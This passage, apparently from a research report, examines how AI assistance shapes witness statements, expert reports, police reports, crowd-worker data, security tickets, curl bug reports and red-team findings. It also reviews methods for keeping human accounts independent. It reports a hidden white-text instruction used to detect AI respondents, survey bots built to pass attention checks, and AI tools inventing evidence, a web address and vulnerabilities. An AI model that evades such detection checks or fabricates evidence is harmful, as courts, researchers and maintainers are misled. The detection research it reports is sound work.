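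A more serious difficulty is that an honest declaration can still be wrong, because people who write with an assistant often don't notice or remember its influence. The working group focused on the result of AI use, which is what matters to a court, but witnesses would probably answer questions about the use itself more reliably. A court could ask what the witness used, when, and whether she had written anything down beforehand, then judge the influence for itself.

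This would also be fairer to a witness who needs help with her English. In its February report, the Civil Justice Council suggested allowing machine translation of witness statements if the witness's side named the tool, partly because the court would also have the foreign-language original. A witness who writes poor English could similarly file her own rough text with the assistant's version.

Finally, the rules are hard to enforce. The February report warned that it may soon be hard to tell when and how someone has used AI, because developers are building it into ordinary legal software. New South Wales gives its judges a list of warning signs, including repetitive, vague language and spelling from another country. But many people write that way without AI, and a witness can ask an assistant to avoid it.

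Courts have never been able to detect most coaching by humans either. They rely on lawyers' duties, cross-examination and the fear of punishment. In England, a witness who signs a statement without honestly believing it is true can face proceedings for contempt of court. A declaration that the witness wrote her statement alone gives the cross-examiner a claim to test, and a chat log found later could prove it false. The declaration will still constrain honest witnesses more than dishonest ones. Someone willing to lie about the facts will also sign a false declaration, while a careful witness may give up harmless help because she isn't sure it is allowed.

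## Court and police cases in which AI shaped the account

Rules about AI-assisted statements only work if someone can find out what the assistant contributed. In several recent cases, a judge or an opposing lawyer has had to work this out afterwards from whatever records survived.

### The Godwin statements

In the burial dispute between the Godwin brothers, Jason Godwin and his former wife Lucie themselves disclosed their use of ChatGPT, but called it only help from a "digital assistant". Judge Klein, who heard the case in the High Court, found the phrase odd because people don't call ChatGPT that in ordinary speech, and Jason could not satisfactorily explain it. If the phrase came from ChatGPT, the program had done more than the witnesses said. The judge also thought that Jason might have been trying to obscure his use of AI, in which case the phrase may have been his own.

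Both witnesses claimed that ChatGPT had left every word of their statements in place. If so, it can have done little except correct spelling and punctuation. Comparing the statements with the first drafts would have settled the question quickly, but the drafts were missing. A note on the case by the law firm Reed Smith, *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, also points out the missing drafts and the difficulty of testing what ChatGPT had done.

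The judge saw no good reason for either witness to use ChatGPT. Both struck him as sophisticated, their word processors could check spelling and grammar, and an earlier court order had set out how to structure a statement. This part of his reasoning would not apply to a witness who struggles with written English.

That earlier order had also warned that the court might exclude a non-compliant statement or give it less weight. Judge Klein did not exclude either statement but treated both with caution. He already had another reason to be cautious about Jason's statement, a recorded phone call in which Jason had distressed his frail father with unfounded claims about his brother. His only stated reason for caution about Lucie's statement was the doubt about ChatGPT.

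It's hard to say how much this caution affected the result. Jason and Lucie both testified that the father had repeatedly said he wanted to be buried in France, but the judge did not accept this because their evidence was "uncorroborated". He evidently did not count their matching accounts as support for each other, which is the right approach for an investigator when witnesses may share a source. But he didn't link this to ChatGPT, and he rejected a claim by the other brother, William, for the same reason. He ordered a burial in England, although William had asked for a cremation and Jason for a burial in France.

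The judgment also deals with a human ghostwriter. A month before he died, the father signed a letter asking a French court to annul a guardianship order. William told the court that he had typed it at his father's dictation and suggested perhaps three changes of wording. Judge Klein was sure that William had composed the whole letter, and gave it no weight. The letter was complex, and its language resembled William's own in the court case. The judge could be sure because William had secretly recorded his father in hospital six days before the signing, and the transcript showed a confused man who struggled to express himself. The judge had no comparable record of what Jason and Lucie would have said in their statements by themselves.

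### An expert's 350 pages of chats

A Texas case left a much fuller record. In January 2020, leaking gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, killing three people. Survivors and neighbours sued 3M, which maintained the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer, Autenrieth, to write an independent report on the cause. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), he received $90,000 for about 30 pages.

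While the plaintiffs' lawyers were questioning Autenrieth under oath before the trial, one of them noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. They paused for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, and he returned with 350 pages. *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* (Koebler, 2026) quotes court records in which Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" and told it that the report should "show how 3M is 0% at fault". Plagiarism Today describes another exchange in which he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at.

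3M tried to disqualify its own expert. The plaintiffs then called him to the stand and questioned him about the prompts. The jury found 3M 30% responsible, and Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, puts the award at $61.5 million for 24 survivors. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

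Accounts of the case differ on how much of the report ChatGPT wrote. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* gives more than 80%, which it attributes to the plaintiffs. Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* gives 85% to 90% without explaining who calculated it. It also reports that Autenrieth admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had produced most of the report, but stood by his credentials. The prompts and this admission are much firmer evidence than either percentage.

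The prompts don't prove that the report's engineering was wrong or show what Autenrieth thought before he opened ChatGPT. He may have inspected the evidence, honestly concluded that 3M was blameless, and then asked for help in saying so. But nobody could check this without a dated note of his earlier opinion, and ChatGPT could produce the conclusion specified in a request whether or not it was true. His report therefore gave the jury little reason to believe that 3M was blameless. The verdict can't be attributed to the prompts alone, though, because 3M is also appealing against two similar decisions that found it partly responsible for the explosion.

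Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes an expert in a New York case over a faulty axe who asked ChatGPT how best to attach the head to the handle only after he had finished his report. The answer matched his opinion. The manufacturer wanted the court to exclude his testimony, but the court saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired his judgement, since he had already written the opinion from decades of experience. ChatGPT couldn't have shaped a report that was already finished, but its matching answer added little support, because it may have been trained on the same engineering texts he had learned from.

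Having no record of a chatbot exchange can also count against an expert. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a family trust, an expert used a chatbot to double-check his calculations. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that he could not recall his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources. The court rejected his valuation as unreliable and speculative, and said his reliance on AI deserved special scrutiny.

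### Who may read the chats

In the United States, two legal protections might prevent a cross-examiner from seeing a chat log and using it. Attorney-client privilege applies only if the conversation was confidential and its purpose was to get legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's chats with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. Before his arrest, he had used Claude on his own initiative to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers argued that the government should not read them.

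Rakoff's first reason was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered enough by itself to defeat the privilege. Second, the chats were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used this data for training, and might share it with third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from it. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But his lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and the documents could not become privileged when he later showed them to his lawyers. Information his lawyers had given him also lost its protection once he typed it into Claude.

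The work product argument failed because Heppner had made the documents on his own. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect a lawyer's thinking, and Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he made them.

Another federal court reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Exlitem's *Using AI for Expert Witness Work*, the court protected the prompts of a litigant who had no lawyer, reasoning that AI is "a tool, not a person". US law on this therefore isn't settled. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* adds that courts may treat business versions of these programs differently if the provider promises confidentiality.

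Rakoff also left open what would happen if a lawyer told a client to use Claude. Claude might then arguably count as the lawyer's agent, and the privilege might cover the chats. The other side may read the log of a client who rehearsed his account with Claude on his own, but might not be able to read it if his lawyer had set up the rehearsal. The effect on the client's memory would be the same in either case.

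Most witnesses are not parties to a case and have no lawyer of their own, so they would have even less basis for either protection. In England, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argues in *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) that chats with public AI tools cannot be privileged and may have to be disclosed. The firm expects cross-examiners to start asking about AI when a witness performs unusually well.

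American courts have gone further with experts, who must disclose the basis of their opinions. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* describes an order in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* that required an expert to hand over the prompts as part of the method. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a decision about prompts that an expert's team had used to choose which documents she would read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. Such an expert could write every word herself and still reach a wrong conclusion because the AI had left out an important document.

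### Police reports drafted from recordings

Police software can routinely give officers an AI-written account before they write their own. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. At launch, the program transcribed the audio from an officer's body camera and used an OpenAI language model to turn the transcript into a report. It did not use the video. Where the audio lacked an expected detail, the program left a gap in brackets, which the officer had to fill in or delete. The officer then edited the text and signed to confirm that she had reviewed it.

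The original version of Axon's software did not keep the first draft once the officer had moved the text into her department's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised this in 2025 because nobody could later tell which sentences the officer had written. Axon chose this design partly to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. California now requires agencies to keep the first draft.

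The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected in 2024 that Draft One could contaminate officers' memories. An officer may have noticed things the camera missed, and she may forget or alter those details if she reads a fluent AI draft before writing her own account. The ACLU had long opposed letting officers watch their footage before giving a first account, for much the same reason.

Axon has told its critics that officers remain responsible for their reports and must edit, review and approve each one. The gaps in the draft also prompt officers for information the recording doesn't contain. This reasonably addresses the worry about errors, since an officer who was present can correct some of them. It answers the ACLU less well, because the officer fills the gaps after reading the draft, and the program can leave a gap only where it predicts that something is missing. Participants in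 the police-report memory experiment had an accurate account to check the report against. An officer could create something similar by dictating her own recollections for two minutes before opening the draft.

Hertfordshire police in England have piloted a program that turns the audio of video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version's statements were harder to read than those officers write, and that some included invented content. Unlike an officer using Draft One, the victim gives her account before the program drafts anything. If the force keeps the recording, others can compare the statement with what she said, although she might still absorb a mistake when she reads the statement before signing.

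### The Derbyshire investigation

Police forces chose to use Draft One and the Hertfordshire program, but in Derbyshire an officer may have used AI improperly. The force told Police Professional that it had opened a criminal investigation into an allegation of perverting the course of justice, involving "a number of cases" (*Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, 2026). It had taken the officer off frontline duties but had arrested nobody. *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* (Murphy-Johns, 2026) reported in June that prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts whose cases might be affected.

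The force did not disclose what the material was. "Evidential material" could mean a witness statement that a chatbot had polished, one that it had made up, or something else, such as an image. The case therefore can't yet support any conclusion about memory or drafting. It does show how widely one person's use of AI can affect evidence, because an officer handles evidence from many witnesses who have never met.

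False information from an assistant can also enter police advice without any such allegation. Sky News' *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026) reports that when West Midlands Police advised on whether Maccabi Tel Aviv fans should attend a match in Birmingham, they cited an earlier game between the club and West Ham that AI had invented. The fans were kept out, and the chief constable later apologised.

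### How the cases came to light

Chance played a large part in most of these discoveries. In *R v FGD*, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been on the night in question. The complainant searched their cloud storage after court and brought in screenshots the next day to help the prosecution. The defence then asked for a full download of the phone, which contained two documents with the suggested answers. Without the screenshots, the jury would probably never have heard about the AI.

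The trial judge stopped the case after the defence argued that no amount of cross-examination could separate the complainant's own evidence from someone else's. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision and ordered a retrial. It relied on the early police interview and on the jury's access to everything the AI had supplied, whereas coaching normally happens in private. That access is an advantage over a human coach, but the court did not know what the complainant had typed, so a jury could not tell whether a detail in a suggested answer had come from the complainant or from the AI.

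Questioning a witness doesn't always establish how AI shaped a statement. *AI in the family courts*, by julia507, gives a second-hand account of a family case, *M v F*, in which lawyers questioned a witness at length about how AI had helped with a statement. The judge reportedly still wasn't clear afterward how it had been used. That is unsurprising if people forget within a week which ideas came from a chatbot.

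In its commentary on Godwin, Doughty Street Chambers doubts that courts can identify AI use without an admission, a clear audit trail or an obvious sign. Each of the cases above had at least one of these. A witness who talked to a chatbot, absorbed one wrong detail and then wrote her own statement would leave no such evidence in the statement. Reported cases are therefore likely to over-represent careless users and disputes in which someone had the money or motive to look for AI use.

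We also can't tell from these cases how common contamination is. Ten known cases could come from 20 contaminated statements if half of them come to light, or from 10,000 if one in a thousand does. The Court of Appeal thought *FGD* was "unlikely to be an isolated example", which seems right given how many people use chatbots, but the judges had no count to base this on.

Disciplinary records have the same weakness. Dorset Police said in response to a freedom-of-information request that nobody had faced disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI between January 2023 and May 2026. There may have been no misuse, or there may have been misuse that nobody noticed or that managers handled informally. The survey of expert witnesses is a better guide to how often people consult AI, because it didn't depend on anyone being caught. To learn how often consulting AI changed the experts' evidence, researchers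 would have to compare their opinions from before and after they consulted it.

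## Field records of AI text in ratings, surveys, red-team and incident reports

Most court statements shaped by AI came to light by accident, but researchers can look for AI use more systematically among crowd workers, who are paid to answer surveys and label data online. Developers collect some of their human feedback from these workers. Estimates of how often crowd workers use AI range from 1% to over 80%, depending on the platform, the task and the detection method.

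### Crowd workers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how much crowd workers' text was AI-written. In June 2023 they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts, and collected 46 usable summaries. They trained a classifier on human summaries from an older study and on summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier classed 21 of the 46 (46%) as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%.

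The classifier was right 99% of the time on test texts, but those were all written entirely by a person or entirely by ChatGPT. To check it on real workers, the researchers recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in 20. The task was also tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the estimate is a poor guide to AI use in jobs such as choosing between two answers. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated AI use on a summary task at around 30%.

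Later researchers relied more on behaviour than on style. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flags pasted text and answers with too few keystrokes for their length. Researchers then compared each flagged answer with its keystrokes by hand.

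For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues obtained ChatGPT histories and submission records from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer while the worker was doing a task.

| Workers and period | Evidence of AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|
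| 46 summaries on Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Classifier trained on this task | 33–46% |
| 49 people on Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Copying and pasting, or admission | 83.7% |
| 50 people on Prolific, summer 2025 | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% |
| 928 people on Prolific, May to July 2025 | Pasting or too few keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% |
| 712,930 submissions on Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | ChatGPT histories | 1.0% |

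Keystroke methods miss people who retype an AI's answer, and they can flag people who write their own answers in another program. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to find out who had used AI. Their 8% figure represents four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. About 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

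Asking people directly whether they had used AI worked badly in Xu and Malkin's survey. Nobody on Prolific admitted to it. On Mechanical Turk 39% did, but most of them had already been detected by their copying and pasting. Trap questions were more revealing. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, such as Alan Turing, when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with one of the other 153 people. The suspected users also tended to call a red ball a "sphere", while others called it "round". Such answers can show that a group contains AI users, but they don't prove that a particular person used AI, since many people admire Turing.

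Copying and pasting alone is too broad a sign of AI use. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, use "LLM pollution" to mean AI involvement in tasks that are supposed to measure human responses. They report evidently AI-influenced answers in up to 45% of submissions, but 45% is the share of participants in their pilot study who copied or pasted anything. In the main study, they blocked copying and pasting, and 4.7% of participants still tried. They also hid an instruction in white text that told AI programs to include the word "hazelnut", and 1.6% of participants included it. Several people who passed all these checks still gave identical nonsensical answers.

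Sehgal and colleagues' estimate is the best supported. Their language model's labels matched a human's for 88 of 100 sampled submissions. The model can't have missed much ChatGPT use, because workers messaged ChatGPT during only 1.8% of submissions. But three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers did not have those histories. They also couldn't see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT had written.

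The 1% figure is compatible with the higher ones because it covers more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, while the keystroke methods were applied to written answers. Assistance also extends to ratings, since about half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or an evaluation.

If only 1% of raters adopted a model's verdict, an agreement rate of 70% would rise to just 70.3%. The average is less reassuring for a developer with a small pool of raters, because 21 workers, 5% of the total, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Even they used ChatGPT on only about one submission in 18, but a different 21 might use it more. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones, including all 60 in which the worker's chat showed that the instructions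 banned AI.

Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The histories showed that 68% of the 408 observed workers had. Shame doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the estimate rose only to 14% when the researchers hid other workers' individual answers by asking only how many statements on a list were true. The observed workers had more opportunities to use AI, since they used ChatGPT every week and averaged about 1,700 submissions each. Some of the surveyed workers may also have forgotten brief consultations among hundreds of tasks.

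None of these studies observed raters under contract to an AI developer. Such raters may face closer monitoring than crowd workers, but they may also spend all day on long written answers, which make it tempting to use an assistant.

### Programs that take surveys alone

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) covers a more extreme case, in which no person answers at all. Westwood built a program that takes surveys as an invented person, with plausible typing errors and reading times. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The test doesn't show how common such programs are, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of the problem.

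In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood does not distinguish between people who get help from AI and programs that work alone. They also point out that passing one survey is easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as automated, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In tests, Prolific's detection tool correctly identified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of people could still classify 124 people correctly by chance, so a rate below 1% can't be distinguished from zero. Andrew Gordon, the study's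 lead author, suspects that the Mechanical Turk responses came from scripted bots rather than AI chatbots, because they were much worse than those of the chatbots his team tested.

Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify these results because Prolific has not let them use its tool. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood has withheld his code. Both complaints seem fair.

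*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher rates. On seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the difference may be because people pay less attention at home. Even a 2.4% error rate is a problem when AI agents are rare. If agents made up 1% of respondents, a test that caught all of them would also wrongly flag more than two people for each agent. Researchers can misread other signs too. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, a team that had suspected bots in its Prolific data accepts that the response times did not establish that bots were present.

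Low pay has probably limited the number of these programs, since running an agent could cost more than a survey earned. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents. Three used free models on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity to run. These free agents completed a survey about AI and passed most of its checks. All nine agents failed at least one check, and their written answers differed most from people's. Because agents can now run so cheaply, current estimates may soon be out of date.

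### Security alerts closed from an AI draft

Work records allow a closer look at what people do with an AI's draft. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether an alert means someone has broken into the network. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI agent that gathers the evidence on an alert and drafts a report. For the last four months, experienced colleagues could choose to use it. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 alerts.

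The reuse score measured how many words the draft and the report shared, regardless of order. The median score was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%, and 59 of the 108 tickets scored at least 95%. The mean is lower because analysts usually either kept a draft almost whole or wrote their own report. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it named the same computers and addresses.

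As with AI-drafted police reports, an unchanged draft may have been either correct or unread, so high reuse doesn't show whether analysts were careless or checked the text. Drafts could also need fewer changes because the agent followed an analyst's own instructions. Median reuse was 98.2% when analysts had written the agent's instructions, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Analysts wouldn't accept the agent's text as proof even when it was correct, so they barely used the agent until the researchers added screenshots of its sources.

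Some important edits also barely lower the reuse score. In 34 tickets, analysts deleted the action the agent had recommended, yet median reuse in those tickets was still 94.2%.

Analysts kept the agent's verdict in 72 tickets, or 67%. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a pattern that looks suspicious but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts had this information and the agent did not, so their disagreement probably reflected real judgement.

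But 34 of the 36 changes made the verdict less alarming. The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's harmless verdicts. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 may have been correct, but a ticket would also be in this group if the agent missed an intrusion and the analyst trusted its verdict. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of the agent's accuracy because they had seen its reasoning. They suggest having other analysts redo some of the tickets.

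In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the uncertainty the agent had expressed. They often had good reason to be more certain, but a manager who reads only the final report can't tell whether a deletion reflects local knowledge or impatience. Analysts did catch some errors. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, and it turned out the agent had invented it.

These results come from volunteers at one university who chose which alerts to give the agent. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and the researchers had built the tool they were studying. Analysts who had to use an agent for every alert might check its drafts less, or might resent it and rewrite them more.

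### Bug reports at curl

Bug bounties pay outsiders who report security flaws in software. curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had a bounty that led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to The Stack. Then AI-written reports began to arrive. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who founded curl and has to deal with these reports, shows one in which the faulty function, the crash and the record of the crash were all made up.

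According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg added a form that required people to declare any AI use. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. He tried banning them, but they could open new accounts. curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

The reports then got better, starting around March 2026 by Stenberg's account. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but much too wordy. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits the security company Aisle's engineers and AI tools with finding 35 published vulnerabilities.

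Good reports still take time to check. In his weekly update of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described receiving about ten a day. His *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that less serious reports would have to be public from 26 October, partly so that more people could help assess them. In November, his *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) described a single email from Anthropic's scanning service that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity.

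A bug report written entirely by an AI can still be good evidence if it includes a way to reproduce the fault, because the maintainers can test it without relying on the reporter's honesty or memory. They still have to judge whether the fault endangers anyone, and Stenberg's slides describe polished reports that are often wrong about this. A reporter who doesn't understand the report can't help much. Stenberg suspects that some people who send code changes to curl don't understand what their AI agent produced, and paste in its long explanations when they should be talking to the maintainers.

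### Red-team reports

Stenberg's slides also mention duplicate reports from people who run the same tools. Red-team testers who ask the same assistant what to try could likewise search the same places.

This would make it harder to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose two testers work independently and each finds 10 faults, 2 of which are the same. The second tester has found a fifth of the first tester's faults, so she has probably found about a fifth of all the faults, which would make the total about 50. If an assistant sends both testers to the same places and they have 8 faults in common, the same method gives a total of only 12 or 13, and the developer might stop looking too soon.

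An empty result is equally hard to interpret. In August 2026, Stenberg wrote that three AI tools, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, reported nothing further about curl. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle's system found six more vulnerabilities within days. Aisle sells a competing product and was advertising its success, but the case still shows that vulnerabilities may remain even when several tools report none.

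A tester may also ask the system she is testing to explain a failure or write it up. If the system misinterpreted an instruction, it may do so again and attribute the failure to the wording. A model's criticism of its own work can lower its ratings, as in OpenAI's experiment with summaries, but it can't cover faults the model doesn't detect.

Researchers don't seem to have measured either effect in red-team work. To measure the first, they could give an assistant's suggestions to half of the testers and count the different faults each half finds. To measure the second, they could ask people who haven't seen the system's explanation to describe the same failure from the log.

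Outside evaluators of AI models can help readers allow for these risks by disclosing whether they used AI to choose the tests, pick out the failures or write them up. Using AI to pick out failures matters most, because a person may never read the transcripts it passes over. Sehgal and colleagues, who used a model to classify workers' chats, set a good example by naming the model, printing its instructions and comparing its labels with a person's.

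The model flagged 73 assisted submissions as having instructions that banned AI, and a person confirmed 61 of them. The researchers could not say how many bans the model had missed. An evaluator who checks only the failures a model flags will find its false alarms, but she also has to read some unflagged transcripts to find the failures it missed.

### Surveys and interviews about AI

AI systems also interview people about AI. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from interviews in which a tool based on its model Claude asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI. Such a tool can ask follow-up questions of far more people than human interviewers could. But everyone speaks to the same interviewer, so a leading question could push many answers in the same direction. A fixed list of neutral questions, like the one ChatCharlie asked witnesses, would reduce this risk but remove the follow-up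 questions, which are the tool's main advantage over a form.

People may also hesitate to criticise a product when the product is asking the questions, or they may be franker with software than with a stranger. A company could test this by giving some participants the same questions on a plain form, or by having a person interview them.

Survey respondents may use AI too. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which surveyed people about AI use in crowdsourced research, nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's drone survey were more comfortable than others with drones filming them in private spaces, and less likely to support strict rules on data. They may have taken these views from a chatbot, or they may have clicked at random, since only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly,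 compared with 91% of the others. A developer who asked the public about AI could get the same kind of answers and mistake them for public support.

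## Tests of ways to keep human reports independent

Because AI use is hard to detect afterwards, courts and AI developers have good reason to keep a report independent while someone is making it, or to measure how much an assistant changed it. Psychologists, forensic scientists and statisticians have developed methods for both, many of them before chatbots existed. Few researchers have tried them on people who use AI, so much of the evidence comes from other settings.

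### Recording the first account

A witness can write down what she remembers before she talks to anyone or opens a chatbot. The Self-Administered Interview is a booklet for doing this without a police officer. Following its instructions, she pictures the scene again and reports everything she can without guessing. She then describes the people involved, sketches the layout, and notes details such as the lighting and whether anything blocked her view.

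For *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence* (2009), Gabbert, Hope and Fisher showed 42 people a film of an attempted car break-in. Half then filled in the booklet, which took about 30 minutes. A week later, everyone wrote down what they remembered. Those who had used the booklet gave 62 correct details on average, compared with 46 for the others. Their reports were also more accurate, with 93% of details correct rather than 88%. Most of the extra details were about the people in the film.

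Nobody misled these participants during the week, so the experiment tested forgetting rather than suggestion. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues later added misinformation before the final test in two studies, reported in *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*. People who had used the booklet recalled 86 correct details in the first study and 26 in the second, while those who had given no early account recalled 48 and 11. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024) found less benefit in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*. The booklet produced fuller first accounts than ordinary written recall, but people who had used it did not report more correct information after the delay, with or without misinformation.

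*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined 19 comparisons covering 906 people. Those who had used the booklet later gave about half a standard deviation more correct details, and their accounts were about three percentage points more accurate. Misinformation did not significantly change the gain in correct details. Two of the review's five authors helped develop the booklet, and the gain tended to be larger in studies that involved its developers. The gain also tended to be smaller when the comparison group had written an early account. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance, but if the second is real, a witness could get much of the benefit by writing an early account without the booklet.

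These results don't rule out the earlier finding that recalling an event can make people more likely to adopt false details later, because a witness may remember more of what happened and still pick up an error. Her first account would still be on record, but it is an imperfect check on her later statement. The booklet drew out more errors as well as more correct details than other ways of taking a first account, and accuracy was about two points lower.

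REF's *The Self-administered Interview* reports that police have used the booklet after robberies, serious road incidents and the 2011 terrorist attack in Norway, and describes a version for workplace safety. An engineer could use something similar before opening an AI-written summary of a system failure. Gabbert, Hope and Fisher acknowledge that a handwritten booklet does not suit traumatised witnesses or people who struggle with writing. The latter could record a spoken first account instead.

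### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Forensic examiners can be swayed if they know whom the police suspect. Under sequential unmasking, which a group of scientists and lawyers proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, an examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and records her conclusion before she sees the suspect's DNA profile. Later versions let her revise the conclusion if she records the change.

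Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian showed in 2011 why the order might matter. They gave DNA data from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that a certain man could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and 4 found the data inconclusive. Differences in laboratory practice may explain part of the disagreement, and the experiment tested whether context can bias analysts, not whether sequential unmasking prevents that bias.

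A rater can follow the same order by submitting her own answer, seeing the AI's, and then deciding whether to change hers. Suppose she agrees with the AI on 70 of 100 replies, then adopts its answer on 9 of the 30 where they differed. Her final answers show 79% agreement, and a developer needs her first answers as well to see that 9 points of it came after she saw the AI's.

Her first answers are protected, but the assistant may still influence her final ones. In the line-up experiments, thinking privately before hearing a compliment largely removed its effect on witnesses' certainty. But in the second autocomplete experiment, slanted suggestions shifted participants' opinions even though they had given them weeks earlier. In a 2021 study of a task closer to rating, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose replacement ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. Several of their designs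 made people think before accepting the advice, including one in which people answered first. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than designs that simply explained the advice, but people still followed some of it.

Answering twice takes longer, and a rater who knows that help is coming may put little effort into her first answer. She may also defend a mistaken first answer because she has committed to it. After seeing a few hundred of the assistant's verdicts, she could learn to predict them, and her first answers might drift towards them. A developer can check for this drift by having raters who never see the assistant's verdicts judge some of the same items.

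### Interfaces that slow acceptance

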